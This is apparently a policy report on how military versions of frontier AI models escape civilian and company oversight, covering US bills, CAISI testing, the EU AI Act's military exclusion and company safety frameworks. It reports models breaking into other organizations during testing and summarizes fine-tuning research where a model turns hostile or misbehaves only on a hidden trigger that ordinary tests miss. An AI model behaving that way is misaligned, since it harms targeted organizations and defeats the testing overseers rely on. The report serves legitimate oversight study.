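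The accord has four layers of checks on frontier models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

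The accord's description of frontier models is broad enough to include a military version, but an outside auditor would need a security clearance and the Pentagon's permission to examine a model on a classified network. The directors would need both to receive a full report. If the company left that model out of the audit, government agencies might not find out, because the reports go to the board.

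Congress has considered compulsory rules. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would also limit new state rules, bears most directly on government versions. Its sponsors proposed it on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

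The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It uses the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning by the developer. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework for each of their frontier models and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. To count as large, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

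The bill's definitions have no exception for military models, though they exclude "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from catastrophic risk, as California's law does. The bill differs from California's law in two ways that could matter for a model the military uses. Theft of the model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt, and the under secretary, rather than each company, would write the criteria for a substantial modification.

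Those criteria might still miss fine-tuning. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, one that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include releasing the weights and adding a feature. Giving an agency the weights to retrain might well meet that definition. But if a company retrained the model itself and delivered it through the same channel as before, it could argue that the deployment hadn't changed.

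### Testing at the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines frontier models more closely than any other civilian body, under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, so CAISI now has agreements with all four companies that signed with the Pentagon in 2025.

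NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Evaluators look for abilities that matter to national security. Developers often supply a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure abilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group.

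Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests would take place in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing. Classified testing is useful because good test questions about nuclear weapons may themselves be secret. Commercial models can be tested this way too, so classified testing doesn't show that CAISI has examined anything made for the Pentagon.

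NIST's announcement suggests that CAISI may not have tested versions made only for the military. It describes CAISI's role as concerning "commercial AI systems" and its early access as covering models "before they are publicly available", which a military-only version will never be. It doesn't mention government versions. But the agreements also cover other research, and NIST calls them flexible, so a company and CAISI could probably agree to test a government version if the Pentagon consented.

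CAISI's ordinary tests of commercial models provide some indirect evidence about military versions. Evaluators often test with safeguards removed, so the results should also hold for a military copy that has the same weights and looser filters. The results are a poor guide to a copy trained on classified weapons research, which may have knowledge that the commercial model lacks.

Outsiders rarely see the test results. The AI Safety Institute published findings on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements did not provide for public transparency. CAISI's position is also fragile because it depends on Commerce policy and the companies' consent. A House committee voted in June to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Doing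 so would make the center harder to close, but compelling developers to cooperate would still take a separate legal requirement.

### National security systems and the budget office's rules

Federal rules on how agencies use AI stop at the edge of a "national security system". Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code defines this as an information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organization on its behalf, uses or operates, and that meets at least one of these conditions:

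- its function, operation or use involves intelligence work, national security codes and ciphers, the command of troops, or equipment built into a weapon;
- it is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions, unless its purpose is routine administration such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management;
- procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

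A model on an IL6 network meets the last condition whatever people use it for, so even a travel-form assistant there is part of a national security system. Maven meets several conditions. GenAI.mil's status is less clear because it is unclassified and much of its work is administration, which the second condition excludes. But officers also use it for planning, and a court or an agency lawyer could reach different conclusions about different uses.

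The definition of a national security system applies to systems, so it can cover a model at some stages and not at others. When a company fine-tunes a model on unclassified data in its own data center, the training computers are probably not a national security system, even if the finished model is later used in one. Training on classified data takes place inside a protected facility, so the exclusion applies from the start.

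The main rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum on using AI that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. Agencies must take precautions with other AI if it is "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. They must test the AI before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and give people a way to challenge its decisions. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the AI or obtain a waiver from its own chief AI officer, who reports waivers to the Office of Management and Budget.

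Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs and a military intelligence unit both use the same model to decide which cases need urgent attention. Veterans Affairs must take all of these steps if the output largely decides who gets care. It must also list the tool in a yearly public inventory. The intelligence unit has neither duty under the memorandum, although military rules may require their own tests. The Pentagon does not have to list even its tools outside national security systems, but high-impact uses of those tools, which would include deciding soldiers' disability claims, still need the precautions.

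The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, has the same exclusion. It requires agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without explicit consent, and to protect themselves from dependence on a single supplier. The Pentagon could negotiate similar terms for a classified system, but the memorandum doesn't require it to. The memorandum also doesn't cover the original 2025 awards, because it applies only to contracts solicited at least 180 days after it was issued.

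Removing the exclusion would not by itself give the government information about training, because both memoranda govern agencies as users and buyers of AI. Veterans Affairs, for example, must test and list its AI tool, but the developer doesn't have to tell anyone in government how many operations it used in training or which dangerous abilities it found.

### Reporting in confidence to a civilian body

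Companies could instead report military models in secret to a civilian body whose staff have clearances. The 2023 reporting duty came close to this. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the most advanced developers to take part in classified tests run by the Energy Department. The department is civilian but looks after the country's nuclear weapons, so many of its staff already work with classified information.

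The main argument for such a body is that it would be independent of the buyer. Representative Lori Trahan wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A confidential channel would meet only half of this demand, because it would inform someone outside the Pentagon about the model but would not inform voters.

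In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues that no outside expert can catch a mistake because the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Liu wants the evaluations assessed by federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. But the Defense Department already pays these centers and would choose them for this work, so they are less independent of the department than of developers such as OpenAI or Google.

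OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that governing AI well requires "visibility" into how frontier capabilities are changing and how AI affects national security. This general position leaves open whether OpenAI would accept a duty to report the models it makes for the military.

Secrecy is the most serious objection to civilian reporting. The Congressional Research Service warns that a store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers, and each additional agency with a copy gives them another place to steal it from. The risk depends on what the report contains. A short notice could disclose that a new military model exists, who trained it, whether the training data was classified, who holds the weights, and how the model did on tests for dangerous abilities. A civilian body could learn a great deal from such a notice without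 receiving the weights or the training data.

Developers worry about delay, and some resisted even a month of early access. Liu concedes that an outside assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. The Pentagon also has reason to object, because it wants new models quickly and could need one during a war. That is a strong argument against making a military unit wait for civilian approval, but a weak one against having a company file a notice within a few weeks of training a model, since the military can keep using the model in the meantime.

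The NSA already measures cyber abilities, CAISI tests commercial models and the military tests the models it installs, so a fourth set of tests could duplicate their work and waste scarce experts' time. That objection is easier to answer, because a civilian body could read the existing results instead. Trump's objection is more basic. He has resisted calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

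Congress would also have to bind agencies as well as companies, or the duty would miss the models that agencies retrain themselves.

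## The European Union's military exclusion

The European Union already imposes a civilian reporting duty that American federal law lacks. Under its AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The company must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its "systemic risks" (such as large-scale harm to public health or security), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain these duties, which also bind American companies that put a model on the European market.

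The act also has a military exclusion, but its wording fits finished products better than the models inside them.

### What Article 2(3) covers

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the act "where and in so far" as companies or governments market, deploy or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the provision in full. It also excludes systems that have not been put on the EU market if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes. An example would be an American intelligence system that runs in Virginia and sends its results to officers at a base in Germany. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

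The exclusion applies to private companies as well as armies. It depends on a system's purpose and applies "with or without modification", so it can cover an ordinary commercial chatbot that an army uses for defense, even if nobody has retrained the model.

Unlike the American definition of a national security system, Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act has no special rule for routine administration. A European defense ministry could argue that everything its staff do, even filling in travel forms, serves defense. But the phrase "in so far" suggests that each use should be judged separately.

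In the text published by the Council of the EU, recital 24 (one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the act) gives two reasons for the exclusion: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. The first reason doesn't apply to the Pentagon, but the exclusion isn't limited to European armed forces, so an American supplier can rely on it too.

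The recital also covers defense systems that are put to other uses. If an army lends a defense system to a civilian relief agency after a flood, for example, the act applies even if the loan is temporary, and the agency must bring the system into compliance if it does not already comply. This could be very hard, because the agency may know nothing about how the developer trained the system, and the army may not be free to tell it.

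A developer that sells the same system to an army and a police force must comply with the act, because the system no longer serves "exclusively" military purposes. The act still does not restrict the army's use of the system for defense. If an army adopts a civilian product, the army's use falls outside the act, but the developer keeps its duties for the civilian product.

The boundary between national security and policing is less clear than these examples suggest. Recital 24 says the act covers law enforcement and "public security" but not national security, yet a counterterrorism unit may do both kinds of work in one investigation. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal essay on Verfassungsblog, argues that the two are hard to separate and that the exception contradicts earlier EU case law, so a future ruling could narrow it.

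### Does the exclusion cover models?

The military exemption in Article 2(3) refers only to "AI systems", meaning whole products, but the heaviest duties on OpenAI, Google and their competitors apply to the general-purpose models inside them. The same article's exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release cover "AI systems or AI models". The European Commission's summary of the act, *Scope and objectives*, also describes the research exemption as covering a "system or model" and the military one as covering systems.

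This could be an oversight. Legislators left Article 2(3) unchanged in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one. That is only weak evidence that they wanted military models covered, because the amendments were meant to simplify the act, not to reconsider its treatment of defense.

The argument for reading "systems" to include models is that the exclusion would otherwise achieve little. Suppose a French company trained a model solely for the French army. If the exclusion covered only the software around the model, the Commission could demand to test the model even when it was part of a weapon. A court would probably avoid that result, and could do so by relying on the member states' powers over national security, which the article protects regardless of who carries out the work.

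An American developer would have a weaker case for the exclusion, because the United States is not a member state. Recital 97 also weakens that case, since it provides that the rules for models continue to apply when a model forms part of a system.

If the French model fell outside the act, it might still be regulated. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, and that outsiders can't tell whether a rule is unpublished or doesn't exist.

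### Models that never reach the European market

An American developer may not need the exclusion. The duties on models apply only to a company that places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, as part of a business. A company that trains a military version in the United States and installs it on a classified American network has not placed that version on the EU market. The argument applies equally to fine-tuned versions and models trained from scratch, and it doesn't depend on what "systems" means.

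The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly. Under its guidelines, the term covers offering a model through a cloud service or copying it onto a customer's own computers, provided that this makes the model available in the EU for the first time. It also covers using a model internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. If a company used its military model to generate training data for a commercial one, the Commission might argue that this internal use placed the military model on the market, though that would stretch the guidelines.

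A government version is more likely to reach the EU market through a contractor. A developer might supply the model to an American software firm, which builds it into a product and later sells it to a European police force. Under the guidelines, the model is then on the EU market, and the original developer is responsible for it unless it had clearly ruled out distribution and use there, in which case the software firm takes on the duties. A careful developer would therefore ban European use in its contract with the firm.

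### The link to the commercial model

The Commission could also oversee some government versions through the commercial models they come from. According to its guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins with the main pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Later training by the developer or on its behalf never creates a new model, however large the run. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, gives the same interpretation.

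Anthropic sells Claude in Europe, and Claude Gov is a fine-tuned version of it. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, the two are a single model. Anthropic would then have to assess the model's systemic risks "continuously" throughout its lifecycle and keep its technical documentation up to date, and both duties could extend to the military fine-tuning.

There are good reasons to doubt that the Commission would go so far. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission adopted its broad definition because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission did not mention military copies. The act also defines systemic risk by a model's effect on the EU market, and a copy kept on an American network has little effect on that market unless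 someone steals it or it escapes.

Still, this is the most plausible basis for the Commission to ask about a Pentagon model. It could ask a company whether it has trained versions of its commercial model that it doesn't sell in Europe, and whether that training revealed new dangers. The answer could matter to Europeans, because a dangerous ability that military fine-tuning brings out may already be latent in the public model. The Commission would have no such basis for asking about a model trained from scratch for the Pentagon rather than adapted from a commercial one.

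### The one-third guideline

Different rules apply when someone other than the original developer retrains the model, as an agency or defense contractor might do with weights it has received. The act does not specify when such a modifier takes on the duties of a developer. Under the Commission's test, the modifier does so if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than one third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

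For a commercial model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the line is

3 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26

The figure happens to equal the threshold for an entire frontier model in California and New York, but here only the computation used to retrain the model counts toward it.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold. The modifier trains the same number of weights as the original developer, so it would need about a third as much data as the original run to pass the threshold. If the model has one trillion weights, the original run used about 50 trillion tokens, and the modifier would need about 17 trillion. An agency that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of military text uses 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning can take much more computation, because the model must produce many attempts at each problem, but a run of 10^26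 operations would still be a very large industrial project.

A lower line applies if the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the line is then a third of the EU's own threshold:

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This could matter for military retraining because an agency that receives a model's weights can count them but may not know how much data the developer used. The billion-fragment run would still fall short by a factor of more than 500.

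The guideline's weakness is that computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behavior. An agency could train away a very capable model's refusals using almost none of the permitted third. The Commission calls its figure "indicative", so it could argue that such training meets the underlying test anyway, but a modifier that stayed far below the threshold would have a strong defense. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present and describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking".

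A modifier that passed the threshold would have to document its own changes and training data and, if the original model carried systemic risk, notify the Commission and take on the further safety duties. Unlike under New York's law, a government agency can be a provider under the act, which defines the term to include a "public authority, agency or other body". But the agency would also have to place the model on the EU market, which the US Army would not do by retraining a model for its own use.

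### What the Commission can demand

The duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can now request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

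The office normally starts by asking the company questions. If the answers are insufficient, or its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, the office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The company must then provide access, which can include source code, or face a fine.

These powers would be of limited use against a classified American model. US secrecy law would prevent a company from handing over classified training data, whatever the EU demanded, and the Commission can't recall a model from the Pentagon's network. It has leverage over the company's commercial models, which earn money in Europe, but using it to obtain American military information would provoke a serious diplomatic dispute.

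By late August 2026 the Commission had sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies, and a spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

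More is known about the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which came after their models broke into other organizations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

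On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

None of these accounts mentions a government version. The Commission has not published its questions, so one of them may have touched on military work. Even a general question about how a company monitors the use of its models could do so, because a full answer from Anthropic would have to say that it can't see what the military asks Claude Gov. But the known subjects are the test incidents, copyright and general safety practice, and there is no sign that the Commission has asked for access to a model made for the American government.

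The dispute over the test incidents could still affect such models. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing "in real world conditions". Lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption may put the incidents outside the Commission's authority, while people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission's view prevails, a company selling commercial models in Europe would have to consider dangers that arise during private training and testing, and would find it harder to justify excluding a military version of the same model from that assessment.

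## Company safety frameworks and government versions

State and European rules leave many of the details of testing to the developer's own safety framework. If the framework covers a military version, the company has promised to assess that version even if no outsider will see the results. If it doesn't, whether the company assesses that version depends on the customer and the company's own goodwill. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so whether skipping a test breaks the law can depend on a phrase such as "publicly deployed" in the framework.

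Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety frameworks, one for the company's own policy and one for legal compliance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is voluntary and leaves legal requirements to other documents. For California, the company wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. It overlaps with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is OpenAI's legal framework in California and Europe.

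When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalize. It has since put its legal commitments outside that policy, so it could probably break the policy without breaking the law, as long as it didn't mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

The table describes the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as of September 2025, and xAI's Risk Management Framework as of August 2025.

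| Company | Which models | Does fine-tuning trigger new tests? | Room for trusted or government customers | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publicly deployed models and some internal ones | Only if the result is much more capable or risky | Trusted users can be exempt from some filters | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions |
| OpenAI | Models deployed outside the company and some internal ones | Sometimes, with the firmest rule limited to models under EU law | Safeguards vary with the deployment | A report or system card at launch |
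| Google | Frontier models, with a review before external launches | No fixed trigger | No specific exception for governments | Model cards and some test reports |
| xAI | Grok models | No fixed trigger | Government agencies may get fuller functionality | Model cards with some test results |

### Public, external and internal models

Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to cover all "publicly deployed" models, as well as internal models that pose much greater risks of sabotage, or of automating AI research, than earlier ones did. Claude Gov is neither open to the public nor an internal tool, so on a plain reading neither requirement covers it. The policy doesn't define "publicly" or mention Claude Gov. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as covering "all our deployed models", which would include Claude Gov, but the policy itself is narrower. Anthropic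 may voluntarily include other models in a report, but that doesn't oblige it to include them in later ones.

The policy does anticipate government use in one place. One danger it lists is an AI system that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets and that could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this danger to arise mostly inside AI companies at first, but adds that it may come to apply to systems "deployed within government". American agencies have used Claude in classified work since 2024, so the danger may soon extend to government, and a report that leaves out the models on classified networks would do little to show whether it had.

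The case for testing Claude Gov is stronger under the compliance framework. Anthropic says this framework applies to "our frontier models", and California counts a model's original training run toward the threshold for a frontier model, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is normally one too. Anthropic may therefore be legally required to apply the compliance framework to Claude Gov, even though its better-known policy does not cover the model.

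OpenAI's governance framework is worded more broadly, covering models that it has "deployed externally". Because the Pentagon is outside the company, ChatGPT Mil and the mission models named in the contract documents seem to qualify. OpenAI must evaluate such models before deployment and withhold them if the remaining risk is too high. The framework does not mention government versions, which leaves the company to decide how the process works for military customers.

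OpenAI acknowledges in the framework that it can't fully study nuclear weapons risk outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary knowledge is secret. Los Alamos, where OpenAI has installed a model's weights, is such a setting, and its scientists could test what the company can't. But the framework commits OpenAI only to engage with national security bodies on how to assess the risk, not to have the laboratory's copy tested.

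Google DeepMind's framework is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before an external launch and before some large internal deployments. Delivering a version of Gemini to the Pentagon looks like an external launch, though Google could argue that its review of the commercial model already covers that version.

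California's law requires a large developer's safety framework to apply to its frontier models, so a company can't exempt a military model just by leaving it out of the framework. But the company writes the framework's procedure, which may require very little for a model that only one customer uses.

### When further training leads to new tests

Anthropic's rule was clearer in its 2024 policy, which required a comprehensive reassessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines the amount of computation with improvements in training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. That version was in force when the Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025.

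Ordinary military fine-tuning would never have triggered the computation test, since it might add a tenth of one percent to a model's total computation, but it might have triggered the six-month test. Anthropic's current policy has neither test. Between its regular reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or when an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A military copy with the same capabilities and fewer refusals would not require one. Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Like Anthropic, it dropped these fixed intervals in later versions.

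OpenAI's governance framework deals directly with later training only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. If further training materially changes what such a model can do, in a way that undermines the case for accepting its risks, OpenAI will update its report. The commitment is weaker for other models, including any version that never leaves American classified networks. OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests on these, for example when it releases an updated version. California requires a framework to explain how the company decides that a modification is substantial, and these passages are the closest OpenAI's framework comes to doing so.

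The Preparedness Framework has a more useful rule, which extends to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including significant changes to its safeguards, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. A military version with weaker refusals could meet that test even if it were no more capable, though OpenAI would decide whether it did.

Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticized the same document for dropping a requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models. The earlier version had called for testing copies that OpenAI fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Although those copies weren't products, the method suits military versions well because it measures what a model can do once someone has specialized it. Adler was still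 pleased overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, which he noted it wasn't strictly required to do.

OpenAI is changing its framework again. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun rewriting it after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI uses that level for abilities that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and "High" for those that could amplify existing ones. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached Critical, still under the old framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A cyberwarfare unit would want that ability, so the rewrite will matter to military customers even if it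 doesn't mention them.

### Who can relax the safeguards

Anthropic's policy expressly allows exceptions to its safeguards. Its protections against chemical and biological weapons include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The exception dates from 2024, when Anthropic changed its rules so that sufficiently trusted users could have a model under access controls and monitoring instead of the safeguards required for general access. In a non-binding plan from the same time, the company wrote that it would make up for the weaker filter by carefully vetting partners on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use.

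Replacing the filters with access controls and monitoring works less well on a classified network. Anthropic can vet the Defense Department as an institution, but the military chooses the individual users, and Anthropic can't see their prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records. The military therefore controls most of the access and monitoring.

The policy does not specify who grants exemptions. The closest role is that of the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee who reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, approves relevant deployment decisions and settles questions of interpretation. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, but the policy does not require approval from either for a contract with the Pentagon. The officer could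 conclude that an exemption for an intelligence agency is consistent with the policy, and the public would have no way to know.

OpenAI doesn't need a formal exemption to weaken the safeguards on a government version, because its governance framework lets it fit safeguards to a model's "release and distribution strategy". OpenAI documents why the remaining risk is acceptable, with advice from its internal Safety Advisory Group. If only a small group of cleared users can access a model, OpenAI could cite that as a reason to accept a weaker filter.

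xAI is the most open about favoring governments. Under its framework, it may limit a model's full functionality to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. One of its main tests of whether a model is safe enough against misuse is also a refusal rate, since the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests on subjects such as biological weapons. If xAI trained a government version to refuse less in general, it would need to repeat that test, because a model that had learned to accept requests about targeting might start accepting others too.

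Secrecy can also keep an assessment out of public view. Anthropic may redact its risk reports to comply with national security restrictions or contracts, though it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. It also promises to share the full reports with at least 200 employees, but it could do this for a report containing classified results only if that many employees had the right clearances and a need to know. More likely, such results would never go into the report, so there would be no redaction to disclose.

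### The constitution and the Model Spec

Safety frameworks deal with extreme dangers, while other documents shape a model's everyday behavior. Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses in training, describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic wrote it for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledges that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it. Its national security models are likely to be among these, since Anthropic describes them as "custom".

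In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company would not necessarily train models for the military on the same constitution as ordinary Claude. Anthropic did not offer alternative constitutions to specialized customers at the time, and the spokesperson said its usage policy still applied to them. It is therefore unclear what text, if any, shaped Claude Gov's values. Claude Gov probably keeps some of ordinary Claude's character, because Anthropic made it by fine-tuning ordinary Claude.

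The difference could matter most for abuse of power. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. An army is one of the few customers that could attempt a coup. A contract can forbid using the model for one, but that doesn't make the model refuse when someone orders it to help.

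In *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, Suzanne Nossel (2026), a former head of the free-speech group PEN America, sees a contradiction between one Claude with firm ethical constraints and another available for almost anything the Pentagon wants, if the model can do it well. She points out that Claude's constitution lets business customers change many of the model's default behaviors. Her description of the second Claude is overstated, since Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon by insisting on limits. But those limits were in a contract, and she has a stronger case for doubting that the constitution, which covers the public model, can reassure anyone about the military one.

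OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's come first, then those of the business that builds a product with the model, then the user's. The versions from late 2025 include a few principles that apply to all deployments, including that nobody should use the models for mass surveillance or to create weapons of mass destruction. Other commitments apply only to consumer products such as ChatGPT. On its face, the Model Spec covers military versions, while Anthropic's constitution may not. But the Model Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI would have to test a military version to know whether it behaves that way.

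### What the companies have shown

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities, weaknesses and testing. No system card or risk report devoted to Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's mission models, Gemini for Government or Grok for Government appears to be public, so readers have only the companies' general assurances.

Anthropic's description of its safety testing for Claude Gov has become slightly vaguer. In 2025 the company announced that the Claude Gov models had gone through the same safety testing as all its other models. In its 2026 lawsuit, it described "rigorous safety testing consistent with Anthropic's commitment to responsible AI". The two descriptions may refer to the same tests. The 2025 statement would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had run every test on Claude Gov's final weights instead of relying on results from the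 commercial model, but it hasn't published enough to show which it did.

A company can truthfully say that a government model had "the same testing" as its public models even if nobody at the company has tested it for some of the things a military customer may want. The usual tests check for dangers in a public product, such as detailed help with a biological weapon. They don't measure whether a model confuses a hospital with a barracks or overstates its confidence in an intelligence report. Anthropic told the court that it had neither trained nor tested Claude, including Claude Gov, for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight.

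OpenAI's promise to supply no model without safety training is also easy to keep. Almost every commercial model has had some, and a military copy would keep at least part of it unless someone deliberately trained it away. OpenAI could even lift guardrails for the Pentagon, as it has reportedly agreed to do, without breaking the promise. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) describes these as "the guardrails that apply to ordinary users", and OpenAI could replace them with others. To test the promise, an outsider would need to know which requests the military model still refuses, and how often.

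OpenAI told the public which danger level Astra had reached and described the model's safeguards and monitoring. Constantin reported that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. In a similar notice about a military version, OpenAI could leave out everything secret about the version's use and still disclose whether it had assessed the version separately, whether the version had reached the same danger level, and who would do the monitoring.

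### Why tests on the parent model may not carry over

Several experiments suggest that a company should test its model again after even a small amount of fine-tuning, however thoroughly it tested the commercial version.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with undisclosed security holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave none. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

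Two of the team's variations are relevant to military models. In one, the user in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security. The code was just as flawed, but the model didn't become hostile. The apparent reason for a behavior seems to affect what else a model learns from it, which is encouraging for a developer whose training examples make a lawful military purpose clear.

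In the other variation, the examples contained insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the user's message. The model behaved normally in ordinary tests and misbehaved when the marker was present. Nobody has reported this in a government version, but military training data could accidentally create the conditions for it. If all the examples that teach a model to refuse less carry a secrecy marking, the model might refuse less mainly when it processes documents with that marking, and a test that used only unmarked text would miss the change.

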